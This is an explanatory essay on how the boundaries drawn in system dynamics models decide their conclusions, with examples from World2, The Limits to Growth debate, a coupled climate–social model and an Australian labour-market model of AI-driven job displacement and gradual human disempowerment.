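# Model boundary choices in system dynamics models of AI's societal effects

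## What a model boundary is

System dynamics is a method for simulating how quantities change over time when they act on one another. Jay Forrester began developing it at MIT in the 1950s to study industrial firms, and later applied it to cities and the world. Researchers now also use it to model what artificial intelligence may do to employment, government and public trust. Whoever builds such a model has to decide which quantities to explain within it, which to take as given and which to leave out. This division is the model boundary, and it can determine much of the model's result.

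### Stocks, flows and loops

The building block of the method is the stock, a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bathtub. Flows fill it and drain it. Auping, d’Hont and colleagues (2024), in *The Delft Method for System Dynamics*, a university textbook, write the relation as an integral:

S(t) = S(t₀) + ∫ (f(t) − g(t)) dt

Here S(t₀) is the amount at the start, f the inflow and g the outflow, and the integral runs from t₀ to t. In one of the book's exercises, smugglers import 4,000 kg of cocaine into a country each month, users consume 3,000 kg, and the police seize 10% of the stock. If the country starts with 3,000 kg, the police at first seize 300 kg a month and the stock grows by 700 kg. If it starts with 20,000 kg, they at first seize 2,000 kg a month and the stock shrinks by 1,000 kg. In both cases the stock settles at 10,000 kg, where monthly seizures equal the 1,000 kg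 difference between imports and consumption.

The stock settles because the seizures form a balancing loop, a circle of causes in which a change leads to a push in the opposite direction. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction. For example, more animals bear more young, which then bear more young themselves. Every loop must contain at least one stock. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy, 2023) points out that without one, a variable would need several values at the same moment.

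Loops also contain delays, since goods take time to arrive and news takes time to spread. Saleh (2000) writes in *The Hard Core of the System Dynamics Research Programme* that a long delay can make a balancing loop oscillate, while in a reinforcing loop it usually weakens the amplification. For example, the temperature of a shower with a slow boiler oscillates because each correction arrives after the need for it has passed.

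Modellers often start by sketching a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join the variables and a plus or minus on each arrow shows the direction of the effect. A simulation also needs an equation for every variable and a number for every constant. The computer then calculates all the values at a starting time and updates them step by step.

Another of the Delft exercises shows how much a causal loop diagram leaves open. An area has 100 muskrats, and each muskrat adds 20 more per year. The authorities grant ten licences for ten traps each, and each trap catches muskrats at a yearly rate of about 0.2 times the population. At exactly 0.2, the hundred traps remove muskrats as fast as they are born, so the population stays at 100. At 0.195, it reaches about 14,800 in ten years, and at 0.205, less than one animal is left. The causal loop diagram is the same in all three cases, with one reinforcing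 loop for births and one balancing loop for trapping.

Intuition does not fill this gap well. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) reports giving 172 people at MIT's management school a graph of the numbers entering and leaving a department store. While 94% could find the minute when most people entered, only 42% could find the minute when the store was fullest. Diagrams are also hard to check. Markus Schwaninger notes that testing a diagram mostly comes down to whether experts find it plausible. His comment appears in *Commentaries on “what is (quantitative) system dynamics modeling?”* (Fiddaman, Musango and colleagues, 2024), a set of replies to the definition that Naugle and colleagues proposed.

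### The boundary chart

An endogenous variable affects other variables in the model and is affected by them. An exogenous variable affects the model, but nothing in the model changes it. An omitted variable is not in the model. RealKM's *The Process of Modeling* illustrates this with a population of hamsters. The number of hamsters is endogenous because the model simulates it. Temperature might be entered as a historical record, which would make it exogenous. Predators, food and the pollution of the hamsters' lake can fall into any of the three groups, depending on how ambitious the modeller is.

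A boundary chart is a table that lists the variables in this way. The chart below describes URBAN1, a 21-equation model of a city, which Alfeld and Graham derived in 1976 from Forrester's much larger *Urban Dynamics* model. The right-hand column describes an altered version from a thought experiment in Richardson's *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking*, in which the modeller replaces the simulated population with a careful statistical projection.

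| | URBAN1 as built | URBAN1 with a projected population |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Population, housing, business structures, jobs, ratio of workers to jobs | Housing, business structures, jobs, ratio of workers to jobs |
| Exogenous | Land area | Land area, population |
| Omitted | Suburbs, transport links, national economic cycles | Suburbs, transport links, national economic cycles |

Moving only one entry reverses the conclusion about a jobs programme. Suppose that from year 40 every business can hire 30% more people. In URBAN1 as built, unemployment drops at once, the city becomes more attractive, people move in, and unemployment climbs back to its old level. The city also ends up with fewer business structures than it would have had without the programme. With a projected population, the programme draws nobody in, because the population figures are set in advance, and it looks like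 a lasting success. Richardson stipulates that both versions produce the same curves when there is no programme, so comparing those curves would not reveal the difference.

In a model boundary chart, modellers can list only the omissions they have thought of. Sterman goes further and claims that a model's most important assumptions lie in what its equations leave out, and that its modellers are often unaware of them.

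### The autonomous trend

Some equations look endogenous even though no other variable in the model affects their results. The most common is K′ = aK, where K is a stock, K′ is its rate of growth and a is a fixed number. A diagram shows this as a reinforcing loop, because K grows faster as it gets larger. The solution, K(t) = K(0)eᵃᵗ, depends only on the starting value, a and the date. A modeller could replace the equation with a table of its values and get identical results in every run, however the other variables changed. K is therefore an autonomous trend, a quantity computed inside the model whose growth no other variable can alter. For the purposes of the model boundary, it counts as exogenous.

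The muskrat model is an example. As long as the number of licences stays the same, births and trapping combine into a single growth rate, so the two loops on the diagram produce one exponential curve. The textbook then asks students for a better policy, in which the number of licences depends on the number of muskrats. This closes a loop, because the growth rate, which was preset, now depends on how the authorities respond to the population.

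In a model of AI, the same choice might be whether to let job losses affect AI capability. Let K be AI capability and J the number of jobs that AI has taken over, with J rising as K rises. If K′ = aK, capability drives job losses, but job losses don't affect capability. If firms instead spend part of the saved wages on better AI, then K′ = (a + bJ)K, with b positive. The two versions behave differently if the outside source of progress disappears and a falls to zero. Under K′ = aK, capability and job losses both stop growing. Under K′ = (a + bJ)K, both keep growing, because the wages saved from jobs already lost continue to fund better AI. K forms a loop with itself in both versions, so the difference comes from whether job losses are also part of a loop.

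Sterman recommends suspecting that any supposedly constant coefficient is really a variable. That seems like a good habit, though a fixed growth rate is sometimes acceptable. It may be close enough over a few years, and a modeller who has no evidence about b may reasonably prefer a fixed trend to an invented feedback. But a reader who sees a stock, a flow and a loop may wrongly conclude that the model explains the growth of K.

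### Looking for causes inside

In a 1968 textbook, Forrester told modellers to draw the boundary around the smallest set of components that can generate the behaviour under study by themselves. The model should therefore include everything essential to that behaviour and leave out the rest. The resulting boundary is closed only in the sense that no outside cause is needed to produce the behaviour; people, money and materials may still cross it.

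Richardson argues that this rule, more than stocks or simulation, is the core of the method. If every cause in a model has a cause that is also in the model, and the number of variables is finite, the arrows must form circles, so looking for causes inside the model leads to feedback loops. Richardson even holds that a study with stocks, flows and loops is not really system dynamics unless it looks for the sources of the behaviour within the system. A milder form of this view is still current. In the replies to Naugle and colleagues, Tom Fiddaman asks that most variables be endogenous, including the phenomena under study.

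Richardson's main example is a Forrester model in which a company fails despite having an unlimited market. The company expands its production capacity when deliveries run later than a target, which it bases on its own past performance. As orders grow, deliveries slow down and the target becomes later too, so the pressure to expand never becomes strong enough. Orders swing up and down and then decline. The managers would probably blame a shrinking market, although the market in the model never shrinks.

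This clearly demonstrates that a company's own policies are enough to ruin it. But a model without a limit on the market can't show whether they did ruin any particular company, because it excludes the rival explanation from the start. *Urban Dynamics* has a similar limitation. Critics complained that Forrester had left out the suburbs, and Richardson replies that the insight into how cities cause their own decay would never have emerged if Forrester had included them. He may be right, but a model with suburbs could have contained the same migration loop, and it would also have given some idea of how much the suburbs mattered.

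### Problems driven from outside

Some people who use Forrester's approach have doubts about it. De Greene (1981), in *Is System Dynamics Theory Complete?*, observed that system dynamicists treat exogenous variables as temporary, pending a better understanding of the real world, and that closing a model's boundary does not establish where real-world behaviour comes from. Barlas (2007), in *Leverage points to march “upward from the aimless plateau”*, raised a more practical objection in response to Forrester's complaint that the average quality of work in the field might be falling. According to Featherston and Doolan's *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, Barlas thought that many projects concern problems the method does not suit, because it is meant for behaviour that arises mainly from feedback and modellers often apply it to systems driven by outside influences.

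Featherston and Doolan answer that this is the fault of the people who picked the wrong problem, not of the method. That defence works, but it is less help to someone about to build a model, who would need to know in advance whether the causes lie inside the boundary. Finding that out is often the reason for building the model. Saleh instead restricts the search for inside causes to "solvable" problems, meaning those that people can bring under control by intervening. But Saleh also counts this search among the assumptions that practitioners will not give up in the face of contrary evidence. If so, a system dynamics model that places the causes inside the boundary is weak evidence that they are there.

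Richardson concedes part of the point with a grid that compares the analyst's view with the true state of affairs. Someone who looks for inside causes of an externally driven problem will search for leverage and fail. Someone who looks outside for the causes of a problem that feedback generates will be confused and will mislead others, which Richardson considers the worst outcome. Richardson concludes that looking inside is always the best policy, at least by a count of the happy faces drawn in the grid's cells. The argument is half playful and mostly about morale. Richardson doesn't estimate the probability of either mistake or weigh any harm beyond how the analyst feels. With AI, wrongly looking inside could do serious harm, since a model in which public protest slows AI down may encourage people to rely on protest when it has no such effect.

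Sterman argues that almost nothing is truly exogenous, and gives the weather as an example. Along the eastern seaboard of the United States, pollution, partly from commuters, builds up over the working week and contributes to rain, which is most likely there at the weekend. An overlooked link like this need not be included in every model, because an influence can be real but too weak to matter over the period a model covers.

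Mixed cases are also possible. *“Open” Systems, Closed Minds* (Seeger, 1992) describes systems that outside events can disturb but that need no outside event to generate their behaviour. An outside event might start a process that internal loops then sustain.

### Disempowerment and the contested variables

Disempowerment means people's loss of influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles. The gradual disempowerment argument holds that this could happen without any sudden seizure of power. Disempowerment is self-reinforcing if it continues through the model's own loops after the outside cause has stopped, and externally driven if it stops growing when that cause stops. Which of these a model produces depends heavily on whether the modeller puts AI capability, state policy and public opinion inside or outside the model boundary, and there is a case for either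 choice with each. Capability depends on investment and research, which firms and governments can speed up or slow down, but the strength of their influence is hard to estimate and a fixed trend is easy to write. State policy can be modelled as a response to voters and tax revenue, or as a scenario that the modeller switches on in a chosen year. Public opinion may shift as people lose work, but it is hard to measure and easy to omit. The effect of including it is also uncertain, because anger about lost jobs could lead to regulation that slows disempowerment, but the same job losses could weaken that response if people who lose their income also lose political influence.

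## How two opposite models can fit the same history

A model in which disempowerment is self-reinforcing and one in which it is externally driven may fit the same history equally well, so a modeller can't always use fit to choose between them. The example below and its numbers are invented.

### One curve, two explanations

Let x be the influence that people have lost, with x = 1 in year 0. One could read this as 1% of all the influence they once had. In the external model, AI progress causes every loss:

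x′ = 0.2e^(0.2t)

Here t is the time in years, and the right-hand side is the yearly gain in AI capability, which comes from outside the model. In the internal model, AI progress doesn't appear at all:

x′ = 0.2x

People now lose influence in proportion to how much they have already lost, perhaps because having less makes it harder to defend what remains.

Both equations have the solution x = e^(0.2t), so in both models x reaches 7.39 in year 10 and, if nobody intervenes, 54.6 in year 20. On this curve, 0.2x always equals 0.2e^(0.2t), so the models give different results only once something moves x off the curve or changes the course of AI. Until then, a longer or more precise record of x doesn't help in choosing between them.

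If AI progress stops in year 10, the losses in the external model stop too, and x is still 7.39 in year 20. In the internal model the losses continue, and x reaches 54.6 by year 20.

Now suppose AI progress continues, but in year 10 people rebuild enough human capacity to halve x, for instance by training officials to take back decisions from AI systems. In the external model, AI still adds 47.2 over the next ten years, as it would have without the rebuilding, so x reaches 50.9. In the internal model, growth resumes from the lower level and x reaches only 27.3.

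The two models therefore imply opposite policies. If the external model is right, people should stop AI progress, because rebuilding delays the decline by only about four months by year 20. If the internal model is right, stopping AI progress achieves nothing, but each point of influence recovered in year 10 prevents a loss of 7.39 points by year 20. Even then, one round of rebuilding delays the decline by only three and a half years, so people would have to repeat it or weaken the loop.

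Someone who can afford only one of these policies has to judge how likely each model is. If both policies cost the same and only the expected loss in year 20 matters, stopping AI progress is better whenever the external model is more than about 39% likely. The history of x can't help with that judgement, since both models predict it equally well.

The external model ties losses to the speed of AI progress. If losses depended on the level of AI capability instead, the model could still fit the same history, but AI would continue to displace people after it stopped improving. After year 10, x would rise by 1.48 a year and reach 22.2 in year 20, without any feedback loop. So a decline that continues after AI progress stops isn't necessarily self-reinforcing, because existing AI may still be causing it.

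In the 2002 lecture, Sterman claimed that results are usually far more sensitive to the model boundary than to the values of constants, although modellers rarely check this. His claim is true of the example. If AI progress stops in year 10, the external model's result in year 20 is 7.39 with a growth rate of 0.2, 6.05 with 0.18, and 9.03 with 0.22. The internal model gives 54.6.

### How much a good fit is worth

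Two real models are unlikely to match as exactly as these do, but the problem also arises with real data. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, calls historical fit a weak test, necessary but far from sufficient. He quotes the economist Phelps Brown, who warned that when many quantities rise and fall with the economy, it is "fatally easy" to fit them with quite a few different equations.

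Sterman still wants modellers to measure the fit, and proposes splitting the error into a constant bias, a difference in the size of the swings and a point-by-point mismatch. All three would be identical for the external and internal models, because both produce the same curve. The field's preference for causes inside the boundary would favour the internal model, but that preference is not evidence about what caused the decline.

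*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) shows how changes in outside causes can be mistaken for feedback. In a Hawkes process, some events arrive from outside and each event triggers, on average, n further events. Filimonov and Sornette used artificial data in which no event triggered another, so n was 0, but the rate of outside events shifted from time to time. The fitted value of n was close to 1, which would mean that nearly every event was triggered by an earlier one. Because the fit assumed a constant outside rate, it could account for the shifts only through feedback.

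Sornette (2026) points out in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that the total rate of events can't distinguish the two explanations, though the delays between individual events sometimes can. A yearly index of lost influence wouldn't record those delays.

Richardson describes a similar dispute about floods. The annual cost of flood damage in the United States rose over the twentieth century. If the floods are to blame, people can do little except rebuild after each one, but if damage rose because people put more property in places that flood, they can limit it by building elsewhere. In a simulation by Deegan, five identical floods, ten years apart, do different amounts of damage because the amount of vulnerable property changes between floods. Keeping the floods, the outside cause, identical is a good way to isolate the internal cause, though worse floods could still explain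 much of the actual rise in costs.

### When a loop can sustain a decline

A real decline would probably have causes of both kinds. A mixed model combines them:

x′ = u + (k − b)x

The outside push u is the influence AI takes each year regardless of earlier losses. The feedback strength k is the further yearly loss that each unit of lost influence causes. The recovery rate b is the yearly rate at which people win back lost influence, for example by organising or by passing laws.

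With a constant push u = 1, a recovery rate b = 0.5 and no feedback (k = 0), x settles at 2, where AI takes 1 unit a year and people recover 1. With k = 0.4, x settles at 10, so the loss is five times as large. AI still takes 1 unit a year, but the loop takes another 4, and people recover 5. Whenever k is less than b, x settles at u/(b − k). If the push stops, x falls back towards zero because the loop can't sustain the loss on its own.

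With k = 0.6, x never settles and keeps growing after the push stops. The decline sustains itself only if k exceeds b. If k equals b, x rises by u each year during the push and then stays where it is. A reinforcing loop in a diagram means only that k is above zero, so the loop may amplify an outside push without making the decline self-sustaining.

Climate scientists are familiar with this distinction. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, calls it a misconception that positive feedback automatically means runaway growth. Roe's formula for the amplification is 1/(1 − f), where f corresponds to k/b in the mixed model. If k = 0.4 and b = 0.5, then f = 0.8 and the amplification is fivefold. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks. With f = 0.65, a typical value in the climate models Roe cites, the warming is about 3.4°C.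 Most of that warming comes from feedbacks, but the temperature still settles.

A loop can therefore cause most of a decline without being able to sustain it alone. With k = 0.4, the loop eventually causes 80% of each year's losses, but all the losses still depend on the push from AI. Filimonov and Sornette estimate that earlier trades trigger 70 to 80% of the trades in a major US stock-index future. Their n, which measures this share, corresponds to k/b, so at 0.7 to 0.8 it is clearly below the threshold of 1.

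The early course of a decline is also a poor guide to which model is right. If x starts at zero, with u = 1 and b = 0.5 as before, it reaches 0.95 after one year with k = 0.4 and 1.05 with k = 0.6. After twenty years the values are 8.6 and 63.9. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that helps to develop better AI, where progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

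Models of AI research often use a stricter threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), "self-sustaining acceleration" occurs if making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, so that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also distinguishes lasting acceleration from a temporary rise in the growth rate. In the mixed model without a push, k > b produces growth at a constant percentage rate, which would fail both tests. So a decline in human influence could be self-reinforcing without accelerating in this sense.

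### Models between the two extremes

The external and internal models are special cases of the mixed model, and many other versions of the mixed model fit the same history. For any value of k − b up to 0.2, setting the push to u = (0.2 − (k − b))e^(0.2t) again gives x = e^(0.2t). All four models below give x = 7.39 in year 10 and, without intervention, x = 54.6 in year 20.

| k − b | Push u | x in year 20 if the push stops in year 10 | x in year 20 if people halve x in year 10 |
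|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3e^(0.2t) | 2.72 | 53.2 |
| 0 (external model) | 0.2e^(0.2t) | 7.39 | 50.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1e^(0.2t) | 20.1 | 44.6 |
| 0.2 (internal model) | 0 | 54.6 | 27.3 |

We can't even tell from the history whether k is larger or smaller than b. If AI progress stopped, people would regain influence in the top row but keep losing it in the bottom two.

The modeller's omissions can also determine whether the decline levels off or reinforces itself. Suppose there are two loops, one through the economy and one through the state, each with a strength of 0.3, while b = 0.5 and u = 1. With only one loop in the model, x settles at 5. With both, k is 0.6, which exceeds b, so the decline is self-reinforcing. Loops can also amplify each other below this threshold. Roe calculates that a feedback that multiplies a response by 1.5 and another that multiplies it by 2 together multiply it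 by 6, rather than the 3 you would get by multiplying their separate effects. Omitting recovery is just as serious, because if b is zero, any k above zero makes the decline self-reinforcing.

*Position*, a paper that develops the gradual disempowerment argument, suggests that distortions in the economy, culture and the state may reinforce one another. Whether these loops are jointly stronger than recovery is a separate question.

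Near the threshold the distinction matters less in practice. With k = 0.4 and b = 0.5, x takes about seven years to halve after the push stops. Raising k to 0.49 lengthens this to about 69 years, so most people alive when AI progress stopped would never see much of the recovery. But small improvements in recovery also help a lot near the threshold. With u = 1 and k = 0.4, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the level at which x settles from 10 to 5, the same reduction as halving the push from AI.

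AI progress might also change k and b. For example, governments that can replace striking civil servants with AI have less reason to give in to them, which would lower b. If AI progress stops while k is still below b, people gradually regain what they lost. If it stops after k has overtaken b, the decline continues, even though an outside cause started it. The curve of past losses might not show when k overtook b. Case counts in an epidemic can similarly hide the opposite change, from growth to decline. In the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, Sornette estimates that from 28 May newly ill patients infected fewer than one other person each on average, but the number of new cases had not yet peaked.

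## World and climate models whose results changed with the boundary

In 1972, changing the boundary of the World2 model turned its forecast of global collapse into one of lasting prosperity. Forrester had built the model for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businesspeople worried about the planet's future. Fifty years later, climate researchers made a similar change by moving public opinion and government policy inside the boundary. Both are among the variables contested in models of AI.

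### World2 and Boyd's technology variable

World2 has five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital devoted to agriculture, natural resources and pollution. Nothing refills the natural resources. Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8*, a teaching module that reproduces World2, gives the yearly drain on them as:

resource use = P × r × m

Here P is population, r is a constant for the normal use per person, and m is a multiplier that depends on the material standard of living. The equation for new pollution has the same form. Resource use therefore rises with population and wealth, but people never learn to live equally well on less, because the model omits technological progress.

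In the basic run, population grows into the twenty-first century and then falls as resources run down. Changing a constant doesn't necessarily help. When the module's writers halve the normal birth rate from 4% to 2% a year, population stays much lower and quality of life rises sharply, but so does pollution, which they think eventually causes a collapse.

Forrester knew that the model left a lot out. According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), a survey of the dispute over the world models, he did not account for how people's values might change once they recognised the danger. He also invited anyone with a better model to present it in the same explicit detail.

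In *World Dynamics: A Note*, published in *Science* in August 1972, Robert Boyd, later known for work on cultural evolution, added technology to World2 as a new state variable (a stock). Through multipliers, better technology reduced the drain on resources, cut pollution and raised food production. These links reflected the views of technological optimists, who expected invention to overcome shortages, rather than those of Malthusians, who expected growth to run into physical limits. With the optimists' assumptions, the model no longer produced a collapse, and living standards rose. Boyd concluded that the model couldn't settle the dispute between the two sides, because its result depended on whose assumptions it used, and that it was therefore a poor guide to policy.

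This is a serious problem for Forrester's case for using such models. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that people usually describe the structure of a social system fairly well but misjudge how it will behave. A computer can correct that mistake because it reliably works out what the assumptions imply. But the optimists and the Malthusians disagreed about the structure itself, so a simulation only reflects what each side assumed. World2 follows Forrester's boundary rule, since it generates its collapse from causes inside the model, but it is still open to Boyd's objection.

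An example with invented numbers shows how adding one variable, improving technology, can change a model's result. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, but the output that depends on it grows by 2% a year. Without better technology, the resource runs out in year 90. If technology cuts the amount needed per unit of output by 3% a year, total use falls by about 1% a year, and 60% of the resource is never used. If technology cuts that amount by only 1% a year, the resource still runs out, in year 125.

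Adding technology prevents the collapse only if the rate of progress is high enough, and in this example the modeller chooses that rate. Technology is then an autonomous trend, so the modeller has only moved it from the omitted row of the boundary chart to the exogenous row.

### The argument over The Limits to Growth

World2's successor, World3, reached a far larger public. A team at MIT under Dennis Meadows built it with backing from the Club of Rome and described the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Hecox recounts that in the standard run, food, industrial output and population grow until shrinking resources slow industry. Population and pollution keep rising for a while because of delays, and then a lack of food and medical services raises the death rate. The team tried more optimistic assumptions about technology, but growth still ended in collapse before 2100.

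In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit published a book-length critique, edited by Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) traces the exchange through both sides' texts. The Sussex group complained about weak data, but Freeman thought the central disagreement was about technical change. Cole and Curnow, two of the group's modellers, were particularly suspicious of the model's lack of economic, technological and social feedbacks through which people adapt. The group calculated that adding continuous technical progress throughout the model postponed the catastrophes indefinitely.

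Some of the missing feedbacks were political. World3 combines all pollution into one global quantity. According to Hecox, critics replied that pollution would first become intolerable in particular places, where people would demand action and get it. A single global quantity cannot show where this balancing loop would start. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the Sussex project, also worried that the forecast might paralyse decision-makers, whose response to current problems could prove it wrong.

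The MIT team answered that it hadn't forgotten technology. The original World3 already included health care, birth control, improvements in agriculture, and the discovery and substitution of resources. Users could switch on other technologies, such as recycling and pollution control, for example by assuming that the whole world would commit itself to recycling in 2005. The team saw technology as socially determined and slow to arrive, and accused Sussex of treating it as free and purely beneficial. It added that endless exponential growth is unsurprising in a model with exponentially improving technologies.

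That last point is a good one, but the team's solution has a similar weakness. If society determines technology, a model of society should include whatever leads people to develop it, but a switch leaves the user to set the technology. Sussex asked for adaptive feedback, yet steady technical progress is not adaptive either, since its rate is the same whether resources are plentiful or nearly gone. In both cases technology comes from outside the model. MacNeil, who writes from an openly post-growth position, sides with MIT and calls the Sussex approach mathematical faith in technology.

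Making technology respond to conditions can also make a model more pessimistic. In the resource example, suppose people start improving technology only once half the resource has gone. Technology is now endogenous, because depletion triggers progress and progress slows depletion. The improvement starts in year 63 and cuts the amount needed per unit of output by the same 3% a year as before, but the resource still runs out in year 107. To prevent this, the improvement has to start by year 35, when a fifth of the resource has gone. If new technology takes 20 years to spread, people have to decide to develop it by year 15, when they have used 7%. The model with the wider boundary gives the worse result here because the outside trend in the narrower model started before anyone had a reason to act. Hecox similarly criticises the Sussex side for not explaining why it could ignore the time societies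 take to recognise a problem.

Later versions of World3 include responsive technology of this kind. Technologies for saving resources, controlling pollution and raising crop yields advance when conditions fall short of a target. The 2004 edition of *The Limits to Growth* describes a run that combines them, in which each technology requires capital and takes 20 years to have its full effect. The simulated world stays populous and fairly prosperous for much of the century, until the accumulated costs begin to reduce living standards. This run also starts with more resources than the standard one, so responsive technology alone doesn't explain the better outcome. Another run removes the limits altogether, and by 2100 its economy produces 30 times as many consumer goods as in 2000.

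These runs show that the early collapse was not a necessary consequence of feedback between population, industry and the environment, but they don't show which treatment of technology is correct. Later events don't clearly support either side. MacNeil notes that world population reached 7 billion about eight years later than the MIT team had projected, and that fusion had still not produced a workable power source after 50 years, although the Sussex team had thought a breakthrough could reasonably be expected within 30. Choosing between the models would require evidence about how quickly societies notice shortages and how much technical progress they can then make.

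### Climate policy as a result of the model

Policy is an input to most climate models, much as recycling was in World3. Modellers choose a path for future emissions, or a level of policy, and calculate the consequences. Volts, a climate podcast and newsletter, points out that nothing in such a model can affect policy. If the simulated 2040s are unbearably hot, emissions in the 2050s are still what the modeller entered at the start, because the model includes no reaction from voters.

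*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) made policy and emissions endogenous. Its model divides the public into people who support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral. Policy is a single stock, an effective carbon price, which changes with the size of each group. A parameter called status quo bias determines how large a majority must be before the price moves.

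The model contains eight feedback processes, which the researchers chose after a four-day workshop and a literature search across several disciplines. One runs through the whole system. Warming changes the weather, unusual weather may persuade people to support climate policy, their support raises the carbon price, and the higher price reduces emissions, which limits further warming. Reinforcing loops can speed up this balancing loop. People tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, new laws signal which behaviour society approves of, and clean technology becomes cheaper as more of it is installed. Supporters who change their own behaviour, for instance by installing solar panels, may also persuade others more easily.

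The researchers allowed the link from past climate policy to future policy to be either positive or negative. A new policy can create industries that lobby for more of it, as wind power did in Texas, or it can provoke established companies into blocking the next step. The same uncertainty applies to a model of AI regulation, where the link from past to future policy could be part of a reinforcing loop or a balancing one.

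Before simulating the future, Moore and colleagues varied a few parameters at a time to see how the feedback loops could behave. These runs partly test the model's boundary, because setting a feedback's strength to zero removes the link. When personal example had no effect on other people's opinions, no amount of individual action produced a major cut in emissions. A strong effect could set off a cascade of further feedbacks that brought emissions to zero by 2100. The researchers deliberately chose the other settings to bring out such tipping points, so these outcomes are possible in the model but not necessarily likely.

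Strengthening the feedback from perceived weather to opinion can leave more opponents in 2050. This happens when people compare the weather with the past eight years. They then sometimes experience a year as cold even though the climate is much warmer than it used to be, and opponents who give extra weight to evidence for their own side become more certain. If people instead compare the weather with a fixed baseline, warming eventually persuades everybody.

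### One hundred thousand futures

Moore and colleagues ran parts of the model over the recent past to narrow down its parameters. In 20,000 runs they varied nine parameters and compared the results with public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. In another 10,000 runs they varied two parameters for the effect of policy on emissions, and compared the results with an estimate that Sweden's carbon price had reduced emissions by 12.5% in 2005. They gave more weight to parameter values whose results were closer to the data.

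The researchers then ran the full model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100. For each run, they drew new values for these 11 parameters and for 11 others that the historical data had not constrained, and held them fixed throughout. An algorithm sorted the runs into five groups with similar paths for policy and emissions. The temperatures below are for 2091–2100, relative to 1880–1910.

| Group | Share of runs | Warming | What distinguishes it |
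|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3°C | Few distinctive parameter values |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8°C | Support spreads quickly, and mitigation is effective and spreads quickly abroad |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0°C | Policy follows the modal path, but technology is less effective |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1°C | Opinion and politics change slowly, and people get used to warmer weather |
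| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6°C | Opinion groups rarely mix, and political institutions respond poorly |

In 98% of the runs, warming ends more than half a degree below the 3.9°C it would reach without any climate policy, and in 28% it stays below 2°C. The parameters that best explain the differences between runs concern how strongly people influence one another's opinions, how separate the opinion groups are, how readily politicians respond, how people perceive the weather, and how effective and cheap clean technology becomes. Moore adds in UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change* that small changes in public support or political responsiveness can sometimes set off a cascade that alters emissions for the rest of the century.

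Individual behaviour mattered much less. It could tip the system in the exploratory runs, but the conditions for this were uncommon once Moore and colleagues had used the historical data. A loop can therefore be plausible, well documented and strong enough in principle, yet make little difference to most of the results. They could find this out only because they had included the loop in the model.

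Feeding in emissions from outside lets climate scientists compare their models under identical conditions, and it lets a government ask what a policy would achieve without first predicting whether voters will support it. But such a scenario can't show why a government would adopt the policy, or how likely that is. Making policy endogenous lets the researchers distinguish a bad outcome linked to, say, unresponsive institutions from one caused by expensive technology. For example, the technical challenges group has the same climate policy as the modal path but ends up 0.7°C warmer.

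The percentages are harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues say their model implies a high likelihood of accelerating emissions cuts, but 48.4% is a share of runs, not a measured probability. For most of the unconstrained parameters, they treated every value in a chosen range as equally likely, and another range could give different shares. The literature described several of the social feedbacks only in words, so they had to write the equations themselves. Eight years of data on opinion and carbon prices also did little to constrain the policy parameters, although the results depend heavily on political responsiveness.

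Moore and colleagues compare their modal path with estimates that other modellers made from existing policies and national pledges. On the modal path, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are 38 billion tonnes in 2030, slightly above the other modellers' range of 30 to 36 billion, and 30 billion tonnes in 2050, well inside their range of 23 to 40 billion. The results are close even though Moore and colleagues never entered those policies into the model. This makes the modal path more believable, but like any good fit it is weak evidence that the feedbacks are right.

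Even this wider boundary leaves out important things. Moore and colleagues take no-policy emissions from a standard scenario and assume that the rest of the world copies the rich countries after a delay. Past climate policy can make political institutions more or less resistant to change, but nothing else in the model can alter how well they respond to the public. The researchers acknowledge that reforms could change that responsiveness and make the behaviour more complex. The omission would be much more serious in a model of disempowerment, because institutions' responsiveness is part of what people may lose.

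## A labour-market model with AI adoption as an outside trend

A model of the Australian labour market leaves out the feedback loop that its builders warn about. In *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*, Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could set off a self-reinforcing recession, in which firms replace workers with AI, people lose income and spend less, and the weaker spending leads to more job losses. The article's preprint, *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024), gives the model's equations, in which spending affects neither jobs nor AI adoption.

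### Four stocks and a one-way chain

The population, P, grows by 1.1% a year, and the labour force, L, is always 54.8% of it. U is the number of underused workers, meaning people who have no job or fewer hours than they want. It starts at 1.445 million in mid-2023. K is the ratio of capital to labour, or roughly how much equipment and software each worker has. The preprint describes the last stock, O, as the rate at which workers become underused, but in the equations it acts as the share of the labour force that U moves towards. It starts at 9.9%, which was the actual share. Apart from population growth, the stocks follow these equations:

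K′ = αK

O′ = βηO

U′ = (LO − U)/5 − λL − mU

AI enters the model only through α, the yearly growth rate of K. The researchers set α to 1.8%, the Australian average for 1995 to 2023, or to 4%, 7% or 10% to represent faster AI adoption. K therefore grows independently of the rest of the model.

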